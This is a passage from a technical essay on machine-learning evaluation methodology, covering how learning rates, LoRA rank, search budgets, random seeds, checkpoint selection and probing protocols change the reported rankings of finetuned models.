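In this comparison, the learning rate matters far more than the method. PiSSA leads plain LoRA by 3.1 points at a learning rate of 0.0002 but trails it by 1.4 points at 0.00063. A paper that used only the lower rate could report a clear improvement. With each method at its best rate, the difference is 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs. Plain LoRA scores 13.2 per cent at a tenth of its best rate, 7 points below its peak, and this is roughly the rate someone would use after carrying one over from full finetuning.

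Tuning the batch size doesn't make up for a poor learning rate. With the rate fixed at 0.00002, PiSSA reached at most 16.1 per cent at any of three batch sizes, whereas tuning the rate gave about 20.6 per cent at each. The best rate also rises with the batch size. For plain LoRA it went from 0.0002 with batches of 16 to 0.0011 with batches of 128, so a rate copied from an earlier paper may be wrong for a different batch size.

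He, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, which covers 20 variants and more than 3,000 experiments. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a learning rate of 0.000001, LoRA-GA scored 64.06 per cent and plain LoRA 52.82. With the learning rate tuned for each method, the best variant, LoRA+, scored 75.59 and plain LoRA 75.51, a difference of one question out of the 1,319 in the test set.

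LoRA-GA does well at low learning rates because its first gradients are about 100 times larger than plain LoRA's, which makes up for the small steps. Other variants need unusually high rates. For example, HiRA scored 16.6 points below plain LoRA on a set of language-understanding tasks at a rate of 0.00001. Comparing variants at one fixed learning rate can therefore make a variant look much better or much worse than it is.

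Some variants kept their lead over plain LoRA after tuning. On the same language-understanding tasks, a variant called RaSA peaked at 81.37, compared with 79.66 for plain LoRA. But He, Ye and colleagues used only one random seed and, for these tasks, reported the best test score from ten passes through the data, so luck may account for part of the lead. Lee and colleagues mention another variant, LoRA-One, that reportedly did about 2 per cent better than plain LoRA after thorough tuning. Their own results don't cover image models or language models with more than 13 billion weights.

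These results suggest that an evaluator who wants to elicit a language model's best performance would usually raise the score more by trying more learning rates than by trying more variants of LoRA.

### The reversal between rank 8 and rank 32

Whether LoRA beats full finetuning can also depend on its rank. Kutlusan and Li finetuned DINOv2-Small to outline skin lesions, using 2,075 training images, and tested it on three other image sets. They compared full finetuning with LoRA at rank 8, a common default, and then at rank 32. Both comparisons used three random seeds and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one method tends to score higher than the other on the same images. The table gives LoRA's Dice score minus that of full finetuning.

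| Test set | Rank 8 | p-value | Rank 32 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2016 | −0.004 | 0.0010 | +0.003 | 0.0023 |
| ISIC 2017 | −0.017 | 0.0004 | −0.002 | 0.3218 |
| PH2 | +0.001 | 0.0117 | +0.003 | below 0.0001 |

On ISIC 2016, full finetuning outperforms LoRA at rank 8 but underperforms it at rank 32, with p-values well below 0.05 in both cases. A paper reporting only the rank-8 results could have concluded that full finetuning is better for this task. Kutlusan and Li point out that a reader who saw only one of the two comparisons would have had no reason to doubt its result.

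The significance test was not enough to support the first conclusion because it tests a narrower claim. Kutlusan and Li averaged each image's score over the three seeds and then compared the two methods image by image. A low p-value means the difference is unlikely to come from the choice of test images. With many images, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant if it is consistent. For the 269 images in ISIC 2016, a simpler test that only counts how often each method wins would give a p-value of about 0.001 if one method lost on 162 of them.

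Every LoRA run in the first comparison used rank 8. Using three seeds made the averages more reliable, and more seeds or test images would have increased confidence in the rank 8 result, but they would not have shown how LoRA performs at rank 32. Supporting a claim about LoRA in general requires runs at several ranks, each with a suitable learning rate.

The test doesn't directly measure variation between seeds either, which could be large enough to matter. When Kutlusan and Li repeated another finetuning run with the same seed, scores on outside test sets changed by up to 0.013, because parts of the training were still random. That run was on polyps, where scores may vary more than on skin lesions, and averaging over three seeds reduces the noise. Still, the two differences on ISIC 2016 are only 0.004 and 0.003, so a different set of seeds might have changed the sign of either. The evidence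 that rank matters is somewhat stronger across all three test sets, since LoRA's result relative to full finetuning improved on each.

The higher rank may also have helped by speeding up training. Kutlusan and Li kept α/r at 2 so that only the rank would vary, and used a learning rate of 0.0001 throughout. Chen, Villar and Hayou's analysis implies that, with this scaling, the best learning rate at rank 32 is half that at rank 8. If 0.0001 was too low for rank 8, it would have been closer to the best rate for rank 32, and some of the improvement would be due to the learning rate rather than the extra capacity.

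Other results from the study fit this explanation. After 20 passes through the data, the low-rank adapters were still improving while the high-rank ones had levelled off. On one set of breast-ultrasound images, rank 16 led rank 4 by 0.030 after 20 passes but by only 0.001 after 40. But on one set of polyp images, the lead of rank 32 over rank 4 grew from 0.046 to 0.055, so that task seems to have needed the extra capacity of the higher rank. Kutlusan and Li didn't repeat the skin-lesion experiments with longer training, so the cause of the ISIC 2016 reversal remains uncertain.

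### Why training more weights can give a lower score

Full finetuning can in principle match any LoRA solution, just as it can match any linear probe, but training doesn't reliably find such solutions. The table gives the average Dice scores on polyps over two independent outside test sets.

| What Kutlusan and Li trained | Trainable weights | Average Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 385 | 0.541 |
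| Head and bias terms | 51,841 | 0.704 |
| Head and LoRA, rank 4 | 74,113 | 0.699 |
| Head and LoRA, rank 32 | 590,209 | 0.734 |
| Everything | 22,056,961 | 0.722 |

Training the bias terms (the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums) along with the head raised the score by 0.163, while going from there to full finetuning added only 0.018. Rank-32 LoRA scored 0.012 higher than full finetuning with about 1/37 as many trainable weights, but each row comes from a single run and this gap is within the variation between runs. Full finetuning came first on only one of the eight outside test sets for polyps, breast ultrasound and skin lesions. The bias-only method had an advantage over LoRA and full finetuning because it alone received a learning-rate search for each kind of image.

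More trainable weights make it easier to fit peculiarities of the training images. On breast ultrasound, raising the LoRA rank from 4 to 32 improved the score by 0.046 on images from the training source but changed it by less than 0.005 on images from other hospitals.

A low score for full finetuning may also reflect a poor recipe. In an early version of their experiments, Kutlusan and Li trained all the backbone's layers at the same learning rate for 15 passes over the data, without a warm-up, and full finetuning looked clearly worse than the alternatives. They attribute that result to the recipe. For the final comparison, they added a warm-up, gave earlier layers lower learning rates and used validation scores to decide when to stop training.

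## Search budget, random seeds and checkpoint selection

Many researchers, like Kutlusan and Li, try several settings or recipes before choosing one to report. The best score tends to rise with the number they try, so the reported score depends partly on the search budget.

### The expected best score

Suppose an evaluator picks n settings independently at random, trains the model with each and keeps the best validation score. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, derived the average outcome. Let V be the score of one random trial. The best of n scores is at most v only if all n are at most v, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all n are below v leaves the probability that the best is exactly v. So

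expected best score = Σ v [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ],

where the sum runs over all possible scores v.

For example, model A might score 70, 71, 72, 72 and 73 at five learning rates, and model B might score 40, 55, 68, 74 and 80 at the same rates. Drawing two rates at random, with replacement, gives 25 equally likely pairs. For model B, the better score is 80 in nine pairs, 74 in seven, 68 in five, 55 in three and 40 in one, for an average of 71.3.

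| Random trials | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.6 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 72.2 | 71.3 |
| 3 | 72.4 | 74.7 |
| 10 | 72.9 | 79.3 |

On average, an evaluator would rank A first with one or two trials and B first with three. B can reach a higher score but is harder to tune.

Dodge and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods changed with the search budget in real comparisons. A previous study had recommended freezing ELMo, an early pretrained language model, rather than finetuning it. Freezing did better with search budgets between about 6 hours and a day of computing, but finetuning did better with 10 days. With less than 2 hours, simple word vectors beat both.

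The formula is exact if the five learning rates are the only options and the evaluator can draw the same one twice. Usually, though, the settings tried are a sample from a continuous range. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee et al., 2020) proved that the formula's estimate is then too low on average, because it includes draws that repeat a trial. The paper's alternative averages the best score over all sets of n different trials. In the example, this gives B 73.3 and A 72.3 with two trials, so B is already ahead.

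### The edge of the grid

Suppose the scores in the example are in order of learning rate, from lowest to highest. Both models then do best at the highest rate in the grid. This probably matters little for A, which gained one point from the last increase. But B gained six, so it might well score above 80 at a higher rate. More draws from the same five rates can't test this, because they only bring the expected best score closer to 80. The evaluator has to extend the grid until scores drop on both sides of the best rate.

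Two models of similar size may need different learning-rate grids. Patil, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)*, tested a new training method that updates only some of a language model's later layers. The best learning rate was about 0.0005 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.01 for Qwen3-8B, 20 times higher. A grid of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.0025 would include the first model's best rate, but its highest value would be only a quarter of the second model's best rate. The gap may be smaller with ordinary finetuning.

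### Choosing checkpoints and stopping weak runs

An evaluator can save several checkpoints from a single training run and keep the one with the best validation score. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) finetuned the 2018 language model BERT for three epochs on four text tasks. They compared checking the validation score once at the end, once per epoch and ten times per epoch, and found that more frequent checks gave a higher expected best score. Twenty runs with one check each yield 20 candidates, while 20 runs with ten checks per epoch yield 600, although checkpoints from the same run tend to be similar. Two models given the same number of runs may therefore have had different chances of a high score if one was checked more often.

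Evaluators can also save compute by abandoning weak runs early. If they start t runs, stop most of them after a fraction f of the training and finish only p, the cost in full runs is

tf + p(1 − f).

On one of the BERT tasks, the best use of a budget of 20 full runs was to start 41, stop 30 of them after 30 per cent of the training, and finish the other 11. This worked because early scores predicted final scores well. But those runs differed only in their random seeds. Runs with a low learning rate may start slowly and finish well, and LoRA also learns slowly at first. Stopping runs early in a search over settings could therefore discard the best setting for one model and keep it for another.

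### Choosing on the test set

Some researchers use the test data to select finetuning settings. *Foundation Model is Efficient Multimodal Multitask Model Selector* (Meng, Shao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to predict how well pretrained models will do after finetuning. To check the predictions, it treated each model's highest score, such as test accuracy, over a range of settings as the true performance, but noise tends to inflate that maximum.

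The inflation can also differ between models. In the example above, A has three settings within a point of its best, so an upward error in any of them can raise its maximum. B's best setting scores six points higher than the next, so errors in the others rarely change its maximum. Selecting on the test set would therefore tend to inflate A's score more than B's.

Selecting on validation data is safer, but a small validation set makes the choice unreliable. RTE, one of the BERT tasks, has 277 validation examples. At an accuracy of 75 per cent, the standard error is 2.6 points, so the choice between two settings a point apart is close to random.

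### How much the random seed matters

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training. Dodge and colleagues finetuned BERT 2,100 times, changing only the seeds. The standard deviation between runs was 6.9 points on RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, and 0.28 points on a task with 67,000. Some runs on the small datasets did little better than always giving the most common answer. The head's starting weights and the order of the data contributed about equally to the variation.

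The best of the 625 runs on RTE scored 77.3 per cent, while earlier papers had reported about 70 per cent for the same model and training set-up. The 77.3 is probably somewhat too high, since it is the maximum of many scores on the same 277 validation examples. Still, a reader comparing BERT with a newer model could have thought one model was better when it had only been given more runs.

More recent language models can vary as much. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to finetune a Qwen model with about 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent on 1,000 questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe they had measured. In the weakest run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41 per cent of the questions,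 compared with 10 and 3 per cent in the other two, so some of the drop may reflect format rather than reasoning.

The number of seeds needed to detect a real difference Δ between two finetuning recipes depends on the standard deviation σ between runs. For a 90 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each recipe needs about

n = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ]²

runs. With σ at 4.4 points, as in the Greek experiment, a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per recipe and a difference of 3.2 points takes about 40. Even these numbers are rough. Three runs are so few that the 95 per cent confidence interval for σ goes from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

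A noise estimate from one model may not apply to another. Patil and colleagues also fully finetuned several language models on specialised text and measured the change in their average score on four general benchmarks. For OLMo-2-7B, three seeds gave changes of −1.5, −8.2 and −8.9 points. For Falcon3-7B, finetuned on the same data, the standard deviation across seeds was only 0.16 points.

The variation between seeds also depends on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance in accuracy over five seeds of 18.2 on a version of RTE, but 0.24 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The standard deviations are therefore about 4.3 and 0.5 points. On RTE, two runs gave the same answer to only 72 per cent of the questions on average. In *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026), a study of models pretrained on genomes, the standard deviation over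 three finetuning seeds was at most 0.6 points.

Safety scores also vary. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), a small Llama model finetuned on ordinary instructions complied with 73 to 82 per cent of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Random sampling of the model's answers probably explains part of that gap.

Seeds don't always control every source of randomness. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed changed the starting weights but not the order of the training data, so the reported spread probably understates how much results vary between runs.

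Whether a lucky seed should count depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If one run produces a model that scores well on fresh test data, the run is valid evidence of what finetuning can elicit, because someone could use that model. But if two models are compared by their best runs, the one with more seeds has a false advantage. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the best of three runs scores on average 3.7 points higher than a single run of the same model.

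### Equal budgets or tuning until the curve flattens

Two common rules for a fair comparison are to give each model the same search budget, or to tune each model until further trials stop helping. An equal budget shows what a user with that budget would get, while tuning to a plateau shows what the model can do. In the example with five learning rates, A is the better choice for someone who can run only one trial, but B is the more capable model.

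Equal budgets are hard to define. In one comparison by Dodge and colleagues, a simple classifier took 1.6 seconds to train and a neural network took 39, so an equal number of trials gave the network about 25 times as much computing time. Researchers also already know good settings for popular models, which has the same effect as a larger search budget. If a model wins with the smaller budget, tuning it more would not reverse the result, but if it wins with the larger budget, the budget may be the reason.

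The same search budget can also be enough for one model and too small for another. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models of different sizes from scratch with hundreds of random hyperparameter settings. For models with 4 million weights, 7.9 per cent of the settings came close to the best possible loss, and for models with 134 million, 28.1 per cent did. Ten random trials would therefore find at least one such setting 56 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 96 per cent of the time for the larger one. If finetuning behaves similarly, giving every model the same budget will tend to exaggerate the advantage of larger models.

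To tell whether a model has reached its plateau, evaluators can plot a tuning curve, which shows the typical best score after each number of trials. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) plotted a curve for DeBERTaV3, a successor to BERT, using 48 random hyperparameter settings. The model typically reached high accuracy within two to six trials.

A curve from a few dozen trials can mislead, however. One study compared two older text classifiers using 25 trials of each. In one sample, the second classifier seemed likely to overtake the first eventually, but in another it seemed that it never would. The study therefore recommends drawing confidence bands around the curve. With its method, an 80 per cent band for the first k trials takes about 6.25 × k training runs, or roughly 50 for the first eight.

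Assumptions about the shape of the curve can reduce that cost. According to Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, the loss near the best settings rises roughly with the square of the distance from them, as in the one-weight example earlier. If γ settings matter, the share of random trials within a small gap g of the best loss is proportional to g^(γ/2). The best of n trials typically falls where that share is about 1/n, so without noise

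remaining gap ∝ n^(−2/γ).

Doubling the number of trials cuts the gap to a quarter of its size if only one setting matters, but only to 71 per cent if four do. This relationship matched 1,024 finetuning runs of DeBERTaV3 well, and the researchers used it to extrapolate beyond the 48 trials in their estimate.

A curve can flatten even when the best setting lies outside the search range, as with model B at the edge of its grid. Seed noise can also keep a curve rising after the search has found the best settings. In the BERT experiments, where only the seeds changed, the best score was still rising after hundreds of runs. The 2025 method accounts for seed noise by estimating the average score at the best settings separately from the noise.

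### What researchers need to report

For their 2019 paper, Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a language-processing conference held the year before. Of these, 74 per cent gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10 per cent gave the number of trials and 8 per cent the range searched. The many LoRA papers that used a single fixed learning rate suggest that undertuning is still common. To let readers judge whether a model was undertuned, researchers need to report:

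- the range they searched for each setting, and where in that range the best value fell;
- the number of trials for each model, how they chose the settings, and what a trial cost;
- how often they checked each run on validation data, and any rule for stopping runs early;
- which data they used to pick the winner, how many examples those data contained, and the winner's validation and test scores;
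- how many seeds they used and which random choices the seeds controlled;
- the score of every trial, including failed ones.

Readers who have the scores from all the trials can draw the tuning curve and compare models at their own search budget. If the best hyperparameter value is at the edge of the range searched, or the curve is still rising steeply at the last trial, that suggests the model could have scored higher.

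## How far model rankings change between protocols

Most of the reversals so far involve a few models, and anyone who searches a large set of results will find some reversals. To learn how often a change of protocol reorders models, researchers have to test many models in the same way.

### One hundred models in one framework

Published scores are a poor basis for comparing model rankings between protocols. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) audited 152 papers on models of satellite and aerial imagery. It found 252 cases in which at least two papers gave a score for the same model, benchmark and type of protocol. The median difference was only 0.1 points, perhaps partly because papers copy each other's numbers, but 47 of the cases differed by at least 5 points. For the model CROMA, two papers reported 30.1 and 62.2 on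 the same cashew-plantation maps.

Lehmann and colleagues built geo-eval-harness to remove hidden differences between protocols. They ran 100 models through the same code: 45 pretrained on satellite or aerial data, 53 pretrained on ordinary photographs, and two simple baselines with no pretraining. The tests cover six classification datasets and 14 segmentation datasets, in which a model labels every pixel. They then changed one setting at a time and compared the rankings.

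| Change of protocol | Models | Average change in score | Kendall's tau | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN probe to linear probe | 100 | +15.3 | 0.60 | 20% |
| Fixed to tuned penalty in the linear probe | 5 | +1.6 | 0.67 | 17% |
| Frozen backbone to LoRA | 10 | +1.4 | 0.82 | 9% |
| Frozen backbone to full finetuning | 10 | +1.5 | 0.69 | 16% |

The first row covers classification, where 20 per cent means roughly 990 of the 4,950 pairs of models. Panopticon, a model for satellite images, has an average rank across the six datasets of 5.9 with kNN and 13.1 with a linear probe. SwinV2-L, pretrained on photographs, improves from 32.8 to 15.8. These averages exaggerate the change in overall position. When all 100 models are ordered by average rank, Panopticon falls from 2nd to 7th and SwinV2-L rises from about 20th to 9th.

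The same seven models are the top seven under both probes, but nine of the 21 pairs among them are reversed, which gives a tau of only 0.14. DOFA large is first with a linear probe but fourth with kNN, where DEO Swin is first. The choice of probe would therefore not affect a shortlist of seven, but it would change which model was chosen as the best.

*How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025) describes a weighted version of tau, now common in research on choosing pretrained models, that gives more weight to swaps near the top of the ranking. A swap between ranks r and s, counted from zero, has weight 1/(r + 1) + 1/(s + 1). Among 100 models, swapping the top two has a weight of 1.5, compared with about 0.02 for the bottom two.

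Full finetuning raised segmentation scores by only 1.5 points on average, a tenth of the gap between the two classification probes. Yet it reversed the ranking of nearly as large a share of model pairs as switching between the probes did, because changes in individual scores ranged from −1.8 to +7.7 points. The comparison is rough, since the rows cover different tasks and numbers of models.

With ten models there are 45 pairs, so LoRA reversed about four of them and full finetuning about seven. This is weak evidence that full finetuning reorders models more than LoRA does, because Lehmann and colleagues chose between two LoRA learning rates for each dataset but used a single rate of 0.00001 for full finetuning. If that rate was too low for some of the ten models, a learning-rate search could undo some of the seven reversals or produce new ones. The corresponding tau was about 0.38 in the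 ultrasound benchmark of Radhachandran and colleagues, so the agreement between frozen and finetuned rankings varies between studies.

The choice of output network also affects rankings in segmentation. Lehmann and colleagues trained four kinds of output network on the frozen backbones of eight models. The rankings from the two kinds that agreed least had a Kendall's tau of 0.40, which means that about 30 per cent of model pairs changed order between them.

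### Small settings and a 1.2-point lead

The five best models in the linear-probe comparison have mean scores within 1.2 points of each other (75.6 to 76.8). Several settings that a paper might mention only in an appendix, or not at all, can change a score by more than that.

A linear probe's score depends partly on how strongly it penalizes large weights. This is set by a number C, with a smaller C meaning a stronger penalty. Leaving C at 1, the default in a popular software library, lowered scores by 1.6 points on average compared with tuning it, and by up to 7.8 points. The median best C was about 2.5 for a satellite version of DINOv3, so the default is nearly right for that model. For ConvNeXt-L DINOv3, a convolutional network, it was 0.006, which makes the default about 160 times too large.

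The effect of pooling depends on the probe. In the models Lehmann and colleagues tested both ways, using the class token instead of averaging the patches lowered linear-probe scores by 0.6 points on average and raised kNN scores by 4.4. The largest gain was 21.1 points, for a kNN probe of the satellite model Clay v1 base. In the main comparison, this model used averaged patches and had an average rank of 87.3 with kNN and 43.0 with a linear probe. The choice of pooling therefore probably explains some of the difference between kNN and linear-probe rankings.

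Normalization, the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network, had the widest range of effects. Normalizing with the statistics from a model's pretraining instead of the test dataset's changed scores by −14.7 to +37.5 points, with an average gain of 1.8. SatlasNet R-152's score rose from 59.4 to 80.4 on one set of aerial photographs. An evaluator who didn't know how SatlasNet's developers had scaled their images would have concluded that the model was weak.

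The choice of input can matter even more. OlmoEarth v1.3 base has an average rank of 51.7 among the 100 models when it gets only the red, green and blue bands. With all the available spectral bands, it has the best average rank, 3.8, among 85 models on four of the datasets. *Analemma ∞* (López-Cifuentes, Martínez-Ferrer and Bravo Pérez-Villar, 2026) reports similar problems for models that take a whole year of satellite images as input. Three choices that earlier papers had left unstated each changed the score of one leading model, TESSERA v1, by 7.6 to 18.6 points, while the top two models were 0.6 to 2.8 points apart. One of these choices was how to divide a map of Austrian crops into training and test areas. Under a different rule, scores fell by 7 to 23 points and three pairs of models switched order.

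Even the averaging method can change the order of the top models, because their scores are so close. With a linear probe, DOFA large is first of the 100 models by average rank but fourth by mean score, 0.3 points behind DINOv3 ViT-L/16.

### Reversal or noise

Some of these rankings would have changed even if the protocol had stayed the same. For each classification score, Lehmann and colleagues estimated a 95 per cent confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the test images. The typical interval was ±0.7 points on a dataset with 5,400 test images and ±3.0 points on one with 993. When two of the ten best models were compared on the same dataset, their intervals overlapped 73 per cent of the time.

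Overlapping intervals don't establish that those models are tied. Suppose two scores come from separate sets of test images and each has an interval of ±h. The intervals overlap until the scores are 2h apart, but the uncertainty of the difference is only √2 × h, or about 1.41h, because the two errors partly cancel. If h is 3 points, a gap of 5 points is statistically significant even though the intervals overlap.

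The models in a benchmark also answer the same questions, which usually makes the difference more certain still. An image that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap. A paired test uses only the images on which the models disagree. For example, say model A gets 800 of 1,000 images right and model B gets 770. Their separate intervals are 77.5 to 82.5 and 74.4 to 79.6, which overlap. Here are two ways in which the same scores could arise:

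| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 40 images | 140 images |
| Only B is right | 10 images | 110 images |
| A's lead | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 95% interval for the lead | 1.6 to 4.4 | −0.1 to 6.1 |

In the first case A is clearly better on this kind of image, and in the second its lead could be luck. We can't distinguish the two cases from the overall scores. Lehmann and colleagues point out that their overlap figure doesn't show whether differences are significant, and they did not run paired tests. Comparing every pair of ten models on six datasets takes 270 comparisons, so about 13 would look significant at the 5 per cent level even if all the models were equally good. A paired analysis would have to correct for that.

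A rank reversal between two models needs stronger evidence than a lead under one protocol. The paired interval for the difference between the models must lie entirely above zero under one protocol and entirely below zero under the other. If only one interval excludes zero, the data are also consistent with a lead that shrank to zero.

Noise alone can produce many apparent reversals. Suppose that a change of protocol has no effect on the true gap between two models, and that a single measurement puts the better model ahead with probability p. If the errors under the two protocols are independent, the measured order changes with probability

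2p(1 − p).

For two equally good models, p is 0.5 and half of comparisons show a reversal. If the true gap equals one standard error of the measured gap, p is 0.84 and the share falls to 27 per cent. At two standard errors it is about 4 per cent. These figures are lower when both protocols use the same test images, because their errors are then partly shared. Still, a benchmark with 100 models has many close pairs, so some of the 990 reversals between kNN and linear probing must come from measurement error.

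The natural control is to repeat one protocol and compute tau between the two runs. Lehmann and colleagues did something close to this on one of the segmentation datasets, comparing the model ranking from training on 5,000 of its 57,890 image tiles with the ranking from training on all of them. Tau was 0.97 with frozen backbones and 0.88 with LoRA. Changing the amount of training data therefore reordered the LoRA results almost as much as switching from a frozen backbone to LoRA, which gave a tau of 0.82. The tau of 0.60 between kNN and linear probing is much lower, so I expect most of that disagreement to come from the change in protocol, although no one has run the matching control for classification.

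One reversal among small text models was within the noise. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compares rankings after tuning on validation data with rankings after tuning on the test set. On one task, tau was 0.929 because only MobileBERT and ELECTRA-Small swapped places. Their scores differed by 0.30 points, while repeated runs had a standard deviation of 1.34.

Rankings from full finetuning can be unstable too, although researchers often treat them as the ground truth that protocols using less compute should predict. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) finetuned copies of one small network that differed only in their pretraining data, with 50 tuning trials for each. On a breast-ultrasound task, the copy pretrained on blood-cell images ranked 3rd, 6th or 10th of 12, depending on which training images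 they used. The 6th and 10th places came from subsets of about 27 images. The copy pretrained on colon tissue ranked 2nd or 11th, depending on whether they scored models by accuracy or by AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The test set had 156 images, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. They also tested seven quick statistical scores meant to predict finetuned rankings, and found low agreement. No score could have agreed well with all of these rankings, because the rankings disagree with one another.

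### What earlier comparisons found

Two large studies of ordinary image models were more favourable to probing. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 models, all pretrained on ImageNet without labels. It scored each model on ImageNet with several protocols and compared how well each protocol's scores predicted the models' ranking on eleven other datasets. Linear probing predicted the ranking best on average, with a rank correlation of 0.85, followed by kNN with 0.84.

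That average favours probes somewhat, because two of the three measures on the new datasets were probes. Finetuning on 10 per cent of ImageNet was the best predictor of rankings after finetuning on a new dataset, while full finetuning on ImageNet was a weak one. Marks and colleagues suggest that training length partly explains this, since a run on a tenth of ImageNet has about as many steps as a run on a small dataset. They used one typical set of hyperparameters per protocol for all 26 models, so some models may have done worse than they could have.

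On ImageNet, kNN and linear probing ranked the 26 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with a tau of 0.60 for the satellite models. The two measures aren't on the same scale, but a rank correlation of 0.99 allows very few reversals. The most likely reason for the difference is feature scaling. The kNN probe measures distances, so a feature that varies between −100 and 100 affects the result far more than one that varies between −1 and 1, whereas a linear head can give the second feature a larger weight. Marks and colleagues rescaled all the features to a common range before probing, which greatly helped some models and made no difference to others. Lehmann and colleagues did not rescale features in their main comparison. Rerunning their kNN probe on rescaled features would show how much of the disagreement remains.

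The other study, *Battle of the Backbones* by Goldblum, Souri and colleagues (2023), drew on more than 1,500 training runs and gave every backbone a hyperparameter search of the same size. Full finetuning improved the relative performance of transformers more than that of convolutional networks, which did comparatively well with a frozen backbone. Probing a mixed collection of models will therefore tend to rank convolutional networks higher than finetuning would. Marks and colleagues saw the same pattern and argued that it explains why masked autoencoders gain so much from finetuning, since these usually have transformer backbones. It can't be the whole explanation, because MAE and MoCo v3 swapped places between protocols in 2021 although both used the same transformer.

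Goldblum and colleagues also report that rank correlations between tasks were typically above 0.8. Models that are good at classifying images therefore tend to be good at finding objects in them, but this doesn't tell us whether a probe and full finetuning rank models similarly. The exception was image retrieval, which compares frozen features directly. Its correlation with classification was 0.49, rising to 0.8 when they left out two models, one of which was MAE.

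### What a cheap probe costs

A reversal matters to someone choosing a model only if it leads to a worse choice. Renggli and colleagues measure this with regret. A user probes every model in a collection, finetunes the B models with the best probe scores, and keeps the best result. Then

regret = best finetuned accuracy in the whole collection − best finetuned accuracy among the B models.

If the best model would reach 90 per cent accuracy and the chosen model reaches 85, the regret is 5 points. Renggli and colleagues usually divide this by the chosen model's error, here 15 points, which gives a relative regret of a third.

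Regret and rank correlation can give opposite assessments of a probe. If all the models finetune equally well, the probe's ranking has no correlation with the finetuned ranking, but choosing any model gives zero regret. If one model finetunes far better than the rest, a probe can order the others almost perfectly and still have high regret because it doesn't rank that model first.

Renggli and colleagues studied 46 image models on the 19 tasks of VTAB-1K. For each task, they counted how many models a user would have to finetune, starting with the highest linear-probe score, to reach the best one. The median was four, and on six tasks the first model was the best. Two finetuning runs were enough for six of the seven tasks that used everyday photographs. But it took 35 runs on a set of aerial photographs and 45 on a task about the angle of a toy, where the probe had ranked the best model second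 from last.

Both failures involve the same two models, NASNet-Large and PNASNet-Large, the only ones with more than 2,048 features. When Renggli and colleagues removed them, the number of runs fell from 35 to 1 in one case and from 45 to 4 in the other. So in each case one of the two was the best model after finetuning, and the probe had ranked it near the bottom. It isn't clear why, but the linear probe used only two learning rates, and perhaps neither suited so many features. The counts also don't measure how much accuracy a user would have lost by stopping early.

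Among the 15 models that differed only in architecture and were all trained on ImageNet with labels, the linear probe did badly throughout. Picking the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy gave the best choice on 12 of the 19 tasks. The probe was more useful when the models had been trained on different data, because it could identify the one already trained on flowers or pets. Renggli and colleagues therefore recommend finetuning at least two models, the one that performs best in general and the one with the best probe score. On the full collection, this did considerably better than finetuning the probe's top two. Finetuning every model for just ten steps was generally no better than the linear probe and was very sensitive to the learning rate.

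A low-compute protocol is a sound proxy when the models have similar designs and similarly scaled features but different pretraining data, the task resembles their pretraining, and the gaps between their scores are well above the noise. It is also enough when the user only needs a shortlist. If the finished system will use frozen features with the same head, the protocol tests that setup directly.

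I'd trust a ranking from a low-compute protocol much less for a collection that mixes transformers with convolutional networks or masked autoencoders with contrastive models, for tasks about position and angle, or for choosing between the top few models. Agreement between two such protocols doesn't help much. The two kinds of head in *GENEB* agreed closely, but both used frozen backbones, and we still don't know how the same genomic models would rank after full finetuning.

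Evaluators can check a proxy on their own collection by finetuning a few models from the top, middle and bottom of the proxy's ranking, with a learning-rate search for each. Models from the bottom are worth including because testing only the higher-ranked ones would have missed the network that came 45th.

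## Giving every language model the same training before the test

Language models can attempt most benchmarks without finetuning, so researchers usually compare them by direct evaluation. This avoids having to choose a finetuning protocol, but the comparison is still uneven because some models have already been trained on tasks like the test, during pretraining or afterwards, and others have not.

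Suppose model A has learned the answers to 80 per cent of the questions in a test with four options per question, but on half of all the questions it fails to match an answer to its letter. Model B has learned only 60 per cent of the answers, but it has been trained on the format and always handles it correctly. If both models pick an option at random when they lack the answer or fail to handle the format, A scores 55 per cent and B scores 70. Once both have had enough training to handle the format reliably, A scores 85 and B still scores 70.

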